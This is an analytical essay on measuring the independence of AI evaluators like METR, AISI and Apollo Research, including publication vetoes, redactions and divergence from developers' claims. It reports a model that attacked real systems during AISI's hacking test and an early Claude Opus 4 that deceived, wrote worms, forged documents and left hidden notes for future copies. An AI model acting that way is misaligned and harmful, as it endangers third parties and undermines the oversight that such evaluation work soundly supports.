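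Many evaluations test a model without judging the developer's claims about it, so the four grades do not apply to them. A progress report by METR (2025) lists capability evaluations of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, with the results on a dashboard. These scores cannot be classed as favourable or adverse until somebody explains what level would be dangerous.

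The pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is more informative but still hard to grade. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish the most it could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. A reader could count this as a clean result with caveats, or as an adverse finding because the tests failed to rule out a dangerous level of ability.

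The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills and published a report in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

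That is an adverse finding about a model, even though AISI was not judging a claim by Anthropic. It was also awkward for AISI, whose set-up had let the model reach the outside world. Engagements like this can be coded more simply, by whether the evaluator published a conclusion that the model or a safeguard fell short in a way that mattered.

The same code would suit much of Apollo Research's testing for scheming. It would also suit tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and by SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats. SecureBio would be reporting an adverse finding, for example, if it concluded that a model could give a novice serious help with a weapon, or that the model's safeguards had failed to block such help. A score of 60% on a set of virology questions would not be an adverse finding by itself.

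### How little a small count proves

METR's five reviews without a rejection are too few to show that it rarely rejects claims. If an evaluator's true rejection rate is p and its reviews are independent, the chance of no rejections in five reviews is (1 − p)⁵. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.45, so at 95% confidence METR's record is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 45%. An evaluator that rejects a third of the claims it reviews would still go five reviews without a rejection about 13% of the time.

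Even that calculation overstates how much the five reviews show, because they are not independent. The March and May reviews both concern Claude Opus 4.6, and METR used some information from an earlier review in its May review. The October and November reviews cover two sections of the same risk report. If the five reviews count as only three independent observations, the upper limit rises to 63%. Treating METR's 16 verdicts in October 2025 as 16 observations would overstate the evidence further, since nine of them concern different routes to sabotage by the same model and share much of the same evidence.

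The other cut-offs are no more informative. With one doubted threshold in five reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 72%. With two adverse findings in five, the interval runs from 5% to 85%.

An outsider would need to see 29 independent reviews without a rejection to say with 95% confidence that an evaluator's rejection rate was below 10%. METR has been publishing about five reviews of risk reports a year, so 29 would take almost six years. By then the models, the tests and probably many of METR's staff would be different.

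Comparing two evaluators takes more data. Suppose one has a true adverse-finding rate of 10% and the other 30%. The usual formula for the number of engagements needed from each is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of seeing a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the numerator is about 2.46 and the denominator is 0.04, so each evaluator needs about 62 engagements.

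With only five engagements each, the tougher evaluator would publish no more adverse findings than the milder one about 34% of the time, so rankings based on such short records would often be wrong.

METR's grades become more severe over time, from "agrees" in October 2025 to "doubts a threshold" in November 2026, but this trend is weak evidence about METR's character. One "agrees", three "faults the evidence" and one "doubts a threshold" would fall in order of severity by chance one time in 20. The pattern also disappears if a grader swaps the grades for October 2025 and March 2026, which were both close calls.

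### What a low or high rate can mean

A low rate of adverse findings may mean that the models are safe. Suppose two evaluators each find 60% of the problems that exist and publish everything they find. If one tests models with a problem in 10% of engagements and the other tests models with a problem in 40%, their adverse-finding rates will be 6% and 24%, even though they are equally loyal to the public.

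Developers can also lower an evaluator's rate of adverse findings by making claims that are easier to accept. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" that month. An evaluator can agree that a risk is low while doubting that it is very low, so it will reject the more modest claim less often. This is good if the developer has become more honest, but the rate falls even though the evaluator's standards have not changed.

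An evaluator that persuades a developer to fix problems before publication will also seem less critical. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. The final figures alone omit much of what METR achieved, and METR deserves credit for giving the earlier figures in a footnote. An evaluator that withheld its criticisms until publication would report adverse findings at a higher rate, but the developer's report might be worse.

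Strict criteria can produce a high rate of adverse findings. An evaluator that requires developers to prove their models safe will criticise more reports than one that looks only for signs of danger, even if both get the same test results. It could also raise more false alarms, although the formula for the adverse-finding rate assumed there would be none. An evaluator that published an adverse finding on every model would never suppress a problem, but nobody could use its warnings to identify which models were dangerous.

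Access may also affect how often an evaluator reports adverse findings. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. For the November review, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. The review with more access produced the more serious verdict. That could be a coincidence, since there was only one review of each kind and they covered different subjects, but it is what one would expect if evaluators with more access detect more problems.

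### Comparing evaluators on the same model

When two evaluators look for the same problem in the same models, the problem rate is identical and cancels out:

rate₁ / rate₂ = (detection₁ × reporting₁) / (detection₂ × reporting₂)

If two evaluators test the same models with similar access and equally good methods, their detection rates cancel, and the ratio of their adverse findings gives the ratio of their reporting rates. That ratio is the most an outsider can hope to learn. If two evaluators with equal access test the same 20 models for the same dangerous ability, and one reports it in six models while the other reports it in three, differences between the models can't explain the gap. Either the second evaluator's tests are weaker than they look, or it publishes about half as large a share of its findings as the first, or the first is raising false alarms.

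This design also needs fewer engagements, because only the models on which the evaluators disagree help show which is tougher. If they were equally tough, six disagreements would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. At the earlier rates of 10% and 30%, the evaluators would disagree on 20% of the models if the tougher one reported every problem the milder one did. About 39 shared models would then give an 80% chance of at least six disagreements, compared with the 62 separate engagements each evaluator would otherwise need. In practice, the milder evaluator would sometimes report a problem that the tougher one didn't, so the reduction would be smaller.

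The evaluations of Mythos 5 show how far current practice is from such a comparison. METR's evaluation in June contained no clear adverse finding, while AISI reported in August that the model had acted outside its instructions in a fifth of the runs. This difference doesn't show that METR was more lenient, because METR tested how well the model could do research and AISI tested its hacking skills with internet access. Both results could be accurate, since a model that can't automate research can still attack a server.

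A fair comparison of evaluators needs the same version of the model, the same question, and roughly the same time and access. Developers could arrange this by giving two evaluators the same brief and letting neither see the other's results before both had written their conclusions. Repeating the tests on a model anyone can download would be cheaper and not need the developer's permission. But an evaluator has little to lose by criticising a company it does not work with, so those results might not show how it treats its partners.

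### How an evaluator could game the rate

The easiest way for an evaluator to seem willing to criticise developers is to publish criticisms that do them no harm. For example, one of the minor issues in METR's October 2025 review was that a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) provides barely any evidence about how reliably it performs complex tasks. The point is fair, and METR honestly labelled it minor, but an evaluator could fill a report with similar points to impress anyone who only counts criticisms.

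Grading by the effect on the conclusion removes much of the incentive, but not all of it. "Faults the evidence" suits an evaluator that wants to keep everyone happy, because it sounds rigorous and the developer can still announce that outside experts agree the risk is low. Three of METR's five reviews have this grade. Their criticisms look substantial, particularly those from May, which would probably have changed METR's verdict if later evidence had not been available. A reader can check whether such criticisms have any force by seeing whether the developer changed its report or tests in response.

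An evaluator can also have a high adverse-finding rate because it criticizes models that hardly matter. If it published ten harsh reports on obsolete models, or on models from companies it has no relationship with, and ten clean reports on its partners' newest models, its rate would be 50%. Calculating separate rates for partners and for everyone else would address this. METR's three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which involved no company, should not count toward its rate for companies that give it access. A much lower rate for partners would be suspicious, though the other companies' models might really be worse.

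An evaluator can easily adjust severity labels if it chooses them after seeing the results. METR's definition of a critical issue has this weakness, because it depends on whether the issue would affect the conclusion, which METR decides once it has the evidence. An evaluator reluctant to reject a conclusion could call a serious problem "significant" without violating its own definitions. It would have less room to do so if it published specific criteria before testing, such as a task that the model must fail or a share of attacks that a monitor must catch. Because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold in advance, METR could doubt in its November review that the company was still below it while agreeing that the overall risk was low.

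Narrow scope is harder to detect because everything in the report can be true. An evaluator can agree to examine only questions the developer is likely to do well on, or to judge a written argument without testing the model. Jurkovic and colleagues stated the limits of their review at the top, so readers can give it less weight, but an evaluator that omitted those limits would get the same grade for less work.

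An evaluator's narrow scope can have innocent causes too. METR's reviews of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covered the sections on misalignment and automated research but not those on chemical and biological weapons. In the weapons sections, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that are supposed to catch dangerous requests. METR specialises in what AI agents can do on their own, so it had good reason to leave biology to others. Still, anyone using METR's verdicts to judge the report should list its main claims and mark which ones an outside evaluator examined, who chose them, and whether the evaluator asked to examine more.

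## Whether unfavourable results reach the public

The adverse-finding rate covers only published engagements, and developers have often been able to decide which ones were published. An outsider therefore needs to know how much of an evaluator's work was not published, and what publication terms the evaluator accepted before starting.

### Why silence reveals so little

A missing report may mean only that nobody tested the model, or that nobody wrote up a dull result, so outsiders can infer little from it. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 of 100 new models and finds a serious problem in 12 of them. It publishes 24 of its 28 clean results but only six of the 12 bad ones, because developers block the other six. That leaves 70 models without a public report: 60 untested, four with clean results and six with hidden problems. A model without a report therefore has about a 9% chance of hiding a problem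 the evaluator knows about. Across all 100 models, the chance that the evaluator found a problem is 12%, so a missing report would be very slightly reassuring.

If the evaluator had announced its 40 engagements beforehand, the public would know that ten reports were missing. Six of those ten, or 60%, would cover models with a problem, which is twice the rate among all the models it tested. The public could then treat a missing report as a warning sign.

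Economists have studied this effect in companies that choose what to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that when buyers know a seller has information about its product and the seller can prove what it reveals, they assume the worst about anything it withholds. The seller then does better to reveal almost everything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this pressure to disclose weakens when outsiders aren't sure the company has any information, because a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, a developer that can block an evaluation nobody has heard of can pass for one with no results to report.

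If a developer can veto publication, the published record depends mainly on what the developer will tolerate. An evaluator that wanted to publish everything could end up with the same record as one that was willing to hide unfavourable results. But the evaluator still decides whether to accept the veto, and usually whether to tell readers about it.

### The publication terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One clause lets assessors use their work in research publications only if they first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Another clause makes the assessor's own work confidential, along with "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An assessor bound by both clauses could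 not publish a finding that OpenAI rejected or tell readers that it had agreed to such terms.

The excerpts contain exceptions to confidentiality. In one excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't apply to non-commercial research using a version of the technology that OpenAI has released to everyone. The research exception would let an assessor repeat its tests after the launch and publish the results, but by then OpenAI would already have decided to release the model.

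METR negotiated better terms for the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies that completed the pilot, and then a public report about the industry. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. However, METR also let any participant withdraw for any reason, without readers being told, until that company approved the use of its non-public information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether other companies joined the pilot and withdrew.

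The option of a silent exit can matter even if no company uses it, because METR risked losing a company's part of the study if it upset that company before receiving its approval. The companies could also have METR redact non-public information about them from the public report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed some interesting supporting details that did not meet that standard, and that METR itself left out certain unflattering claims.

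Anthropic had more power over METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it is little evidence of how a veto affects reviews in general, because only reviews the developer decides not to block are published, and reviewers know about the veto while they are writing.

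Jurkovic and colleagues expected later engagements to have different terms. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The documents METR published on 5 November put this newer approach into practice. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

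| Engagement or contract | Developer's power to stop publication | Developer's power to redact | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Could refuse written approval | Could make approval depend on changes | Very little, since the terms were confidential |
| METR's four-company pilot, May 2026 | No veto over the industry report, but each company could leave silently | Could remove its own non-public information | METR disclosed the terms and the redactions it judged highly relevant |
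| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Full veto | Could remove any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | METR kept control of its conclusions | Could remove any non-public information | METR could disclose redactions and whether they mattered |

### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of the newer terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it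 wanted evaluators to share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions.

METR disclosed this at the top of the report and included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under silent-exit terms, readers might never have learned about that check.

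Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since one worry about this research is that companies are racing each other. But it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest exactly, so an outsider can't tell which motive was decisive. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

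Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then tried to obtain the missing evidence. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reported that Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, asking for the full text by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave one explanation for all the redactions in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

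Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify refusing to show it privately to a parliamentary committee. That seems right, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak. A confidential copy would let the committee check whether METR's public conclusions fit the evidence, which no reader can do at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thought the existing ones worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. He also suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

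The episode is favourable but incomplete evidence about METR. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would probably not have opened its report by stating how much Anthropic had redacted. But readers have to trust METR about what the redacted evidence implied. Mowshowitz read METR as hinting that its full case was stronger than the public one. The full case could also be weaker in places, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

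Ajeya Cotra of METR had described this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the report came out. She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluator's judgment. One benefit she listed is that companies would find it much harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. She accepted that some secrecy is unavoidable, and noted that METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident had included an appendix on methods but not the prompts it used. The November assessment fell well short of her standard, though mostly because of Anthropic's decisions.

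### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Some unfavourable findings have reached the public through the developer. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version for scheming. Apollo found that it strategically deceived people far more than earlier models did, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. In Apollo's tests, the model tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic published the advice in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), the testing and safety document that accompanied the release.

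Apollo clearly told Anthropic something it did not want to hear, and few published findings by an evaluator have been so blunt. The finding is weaker evidence of loyalty to the public, because Anthropic chose to publish it and could by then add that it had largely fixed the underlying problem before release. Bad news about a version nobody will use harms a company much less than bad news about the product it is launching. Outsiders also can't tell whether Apollo has given similar advice to other developers that kept it private.

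A harsh finding in a developer's own document counts in favour of both the developer and the evaluator, but it does not show what the evaluator would have done if the developer had left the finding out.

### Five indicators of publication

An outsider can record five things about each engagement without seeing any of its confidential results.

| Indicator | How to record it | What should worry a reader | Innocent explanation |
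|---|---|---|---|
| Published share | Published engagements divided by known engagements | A low share, or one that falls after a dispute | Nobody wrote up some dull results |
| Delay | Days from the developer's release or report to the evaluator's publication | Adverse results that take longer than clean ones | Serious findings need more checking |
| Venue | The evaluator's own site or the developer's document, and who could edit the text | Findings that appear only in text the developer could edit | The evaluator has few readers of its own |
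| Veto right | Yes, no or undisclosed | A veto that the evaluator does not mention | A new evaluator may have had little bargaining power |
| Redaction statement | Whether it lists what is missing and how much it mattered | The same vague sentence in every report | A detailed list could itself reveal a secret |

To calculate the share of engagements with published results, an outsider needs a list of known engagements, which they can assemble from developers' announcements, system cards and evaluators' own pages. For example, Anthropic's October announcement named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, so readers can now watch for each one's results. METR also said it tentatively planned to repeat its industry pilot in late 2026. If one of the original four companies is missing from the next report, readers can ask why, although the company may have declined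 to take part.

Findings have reached the public slowly compared with the pace of AI development. METR published its critical review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report's date. The pilot report came out 64 days after its assessment window closed. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and METR published a summary of its advice on testing them 79 days later, on 23 October. METR's November 2026 verdict on whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold covered the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July.

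None of these delays is evidence of favouritism by itself, since an evaluator that takes ten weeks to publish every result is merely slow. It would be suspicious if an evaluator published favourable results in two weeks and unfavourable ones in ten, but too few dates are available to establish that pattern.

The venue where a result appears is easy to record, but it is better to record who had the last chance to edit the text. METR drafted the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic then had the chance to edit it. METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card, and later posted the same text on its own site with a note explaining this (METR, 2026). A reader who looked only at the web address would classify the summary as METR's own publication, even though Anthropic had been able to edit every sentence.

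Redaction statements vary greatly in how informative they are. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, it stated that the redactions had not affected its conclusions. Lucas Sato then listed them for a reader on the forum LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. With this list, readers can at least judge whether METR's statement is plausible.

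An evaluator also helps readers by admitting what it did not check. For its October 2025 review, METR saw Anthropic's risk report both with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the redactions misled the public. In the updated version of its May 2026 review, by contrast, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Without this disclosure, a reader might have seen that the report contained no redactions for METR to comment on and assumed that METR had approved the omissions.

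### How much the missing reports could matter

If outsiders know how many engagements took place, they can calculate how much the unpublished ones could change the adverse-finding rate. Let N be the number of known engagements, m the number published and a the number published with an adverse finding. In the best case for the models, none of the unpublished engagements produced an adverse finding. In the worst case, all of them did. So:

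a/N ≤ true adverse-finding rate ≤ (a + N − m)/N

The "true" rate here is the share of engagements in which the evaluator reached an adverse conclusion, whether or not it published it.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 known engagements and has published reports on 12, three of them with adverse findings. Adverse findings therefore appear in 25% of the published reports (3/12). Across all 20 engagements, the rate would be 15% (3/20) if the eight unpublished ones had no adverse findings and 55% (11/20) if they all did. This 40-point gap equals the unpublished share of engagements, so each additional report would narrow it by five points.

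These bounds hold no matter how the developer or evaluator chose what to publish, but further assumptions can narrow them. If unpublished results are at least as likely to be adverse as published ones, which seems reasonable when developers can block publication, the true rate of adverse results is between 25% and 55%.

The reporting rate is the share of discovered problems that an evaluator publishes. By the same figures, this evaluator published three problems and found between three and 11, so its reporting rate was between 27% and 100%. An evaluator that published all 20 engagements would have a rate of 100% by this measure, although readers would still have to trust that its reports were accurate.

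### How medicine dealt with missing trials

Drug trials show that accuracy is not guaranteed. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of the trials it ran to support the drug, including the failures. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

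| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) had positive results. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. On average, the published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference arose because companies and researchers didn't submit articles and how much because journals rejected them.

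The bounds would have misled a careful reader here. Someone who knew that 51 of the 74 trials were published, and that three of those reported a failure, would have calculated that between 4% and 35% of all the trials had failed. The correct figure was 49%. The upper bound was too low because the formula assumes that published reports are accurate, and 11 unsuccessful trials appeared in journals as successes. In AI evaluation, a developer could create a similar error by editing an evaluator's summary until a bad result sounded harmless. The published share would then be high, which would make the bounds narrow but wrong.

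Medicine responded mainly by making researchers register trials publicly in advance. Each entry records that the trial exists and what it will measure, so the researchers cannot easily drop it or choose a more flattering measure later. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient enrols. A 2007 US law also required many trials to report their results on a public register.

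*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease from before and after these changes. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register that measure in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things changed too, including the standard of ordinary care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

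Journals' reporting of antidepressant trials improved, but only partly. In a 2022 update of their study, Turner and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported seven of 15 unsuccessful trials of newer drugs, compared with about one in ten for older drugs.

Registration also doesn't force anyone to publish. DeVito and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and eventually for 64%. But the researchers could calculate these figures and name the sponsors responsible only because the trials were on a register. An outsider who tried to do the same for AI evaluations would not know how many there had been.

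An evaluator could register each AI engagement in a short entry, recording the developer, the question, the starting date and the publication terms before anyone knew the results. The entry could leave out an unreleased model's name until its release, in case the developer objected to revealing it. Getting evaluators to register would be harder. Drug companies registered their trials because journals and the law required it, and no comparable authority has yet required it of AI evaluators.

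### How an evaluator could game these indicators

An evaluator could end every report by stating that no redaction affected its conclusions, and nobody could prove it wrong, because the evaluator decides what counts as important. In its pilot, METR stated that it had noted every important redaction, which was compatible with the loss of several supporting details. These assurances deserve more weight if the evaluator has sometimes reported a redaction that did matter, as METR did in November. Readers can also check whether the statement describes the missing material or would fit any report equally well.

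An evaluator could raise its published share by adding easy engagements. Suppose the evaluator with 20 engagements, 12 of them published, runs ten undemanding tests in which it expects to find no problems, and publishes them all. Its published share rises from 60% to 73%, and the upper bound on its adverse-finding rate falls from 55% to 37%, even though the same eight reports remain unpublished. Calculating the share separately for major engagements, such as pre-release tests and reviews of risk reports, would prevent most of this.

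An evaluator that publishes its clean results at once and its adverse ones a year later will eventually have published 100% of its results, but the adverse findings will concern models that few people still use. Counting only results published within, say, 90 days of the developer's decision would reveal the delay. It would also penalise an evaluator when the developer took three months to approve the text, so the evaluator should publish the date on which it submitted its draft.

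Delay can also make a verdict more favourable, because an evaluator could wait for reassuring evidence and report only its final view. In its May 2026 review, METR published its judgment both with and without the evidence that had appeared since the model's release, so readers could see what difference the later evidence made.

Unannounced engagements are the hardest to deal with, because they remove bad results from both the numerator and the denominator of the adverse-finding rate. If the evaluator in the earlier example had conducted five more engagements without announcing them, its true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 64%, while outsiders would still calculate 15% to 55%. An evaluator that announced an engagement only after the developer had agreed to publication would have a published share of 100%, however many reports the developer had blocked.

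Outsiders can find some of these cases by comparing public accounts. A developer may thank an evaluator in a system card for work that the evaluator's own site never mentions, or a former employee may describe a test that neither organisation has acknowledged. An evaluator could make the check easier by publishing the total number of engagements it started each year, even if it could not name the developers. A contract that makes its own terms confidential might forbid even that, in which case the evaluator could at least tell readers that it is not allowed to give the number.

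## How often an evaluator publicly contradicts the developer

A divergence is a difference between what an evaluator and a developer have published on the same question, so anyone can check it. Some divergences are also adverse findings, but either can occur without the other. The UK's AI Security Institute made an adverse finding when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, but this contradicted no particular claim by Anthropic. An evaluator can also contradict a developer without finding anything dangerous, for example by measuring a lower score than the company advertised.

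### Four levels of divergence

| Level | What the evaluator disputes | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A measurement or estimate | The developer reports that a filter stops 99% of attacks, and the evaluator measures 90% |
| Evidence | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claim | The evaluator thinks the developer tried too few kinds of attack |
| Threshold | Which side of a stated limit the model is on | The developer places the model below its limit, and the evaluator thinks it is above |
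| Conclusion | The developer's overall judgment | The developer considers the risk low, and the evaluator considers it high |

Disagreements at each level are best recorded separately, because a large gap at one level can exist without any at the others. If one organisation finds that a filter stops 99% of attacks and the other finds 90%, their estimates of how many get through differ tenfold, yet both might still call the risk low. Near a threshold, a tiny numerical difference can lead them to opposite conclusions.

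At every level, an evaluator can contradict a developer only if the developer has made a precise enough claim. A company's announcement that AI is making its staff much more productive is too vague to refute. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asked Anthropic what question its staff had answered in a productivity survey and how long they had spent answering it. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to state its own view in precisely defined terms, such as how many times faster AI makes each researcher's work.

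Precision matters because people use "how much AI speeds up research" to mean several different quantities. Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). He calculated that if each line was worth as much as before, researchers were getting more than twice as much done overall, though some of his colleagues disagree.

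Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the other direction, starting from the pace of AI progress and estimating how fast researchers would have to work to produce it. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies output only by the square root of two, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, because the easier ideas are found first.

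| Quantity | Estimate for Anthropic in 2026 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 rate | Anthropic, as cited by Kwa |
| A researcher's total output | More than 2 times | Kwa's calculation |
| Staff's impression of their own speed | About 12 times | Informal staff polls, reported by Brinsa |
| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Perhaps 10 times | Cotra's calculation |
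| Pace of improvement in the models | About 2 times | METR's assessment |

These figures could all be correct at once. An evaluator that reported a tenfold speed-up in labour would not contradict a developer that reported a twofold speed-up in progress, although a headline could easily make it look that way.

The divergence rate is the number of claims the evaluator contradicted divided by the number of checkable claims it examined. If a developer makes 20 claims, eight of them precise enough to check, and the evaluator examines five of those eight and contradicts two, the rate is 40%. Dividing by all 20 claims would give 10%, and the developer could lower the rate by adding vague claims.

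### METR's May 2026 review

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, long before automating it fully.

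The miscount is the easiest of these problems to verify, but it probably mattered least. The small sample is a much bigger problem. Suppose Anthropic had asked 16 people whether the model could do a researcher's job, and 15 had answered, all "no". At 95% confidence, up to 18% of similar staff might still have said "yes". Wrongly counting the missing answer as a sixteenth "no" lowers that limit only to 17%.

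METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The two organisations therefore disagreed only about the evidence and, trivially, about a number.

### METR's November 2026 review

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast. The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

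METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was therefore literally true on this indicator, but METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR was criticizing the impression the public wording gave, which an outsider could not have checked without the private figures.

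The difference mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had changed the threshold since its previous report, according to the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), so METR's May and November verdicts relate to different versions of it.

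METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two organizations therefore disagreed about the threshold, even though their numbers hardly differed.

In a separate assessment, most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR had also seen stronger evidence, which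 Anthropic redacted.

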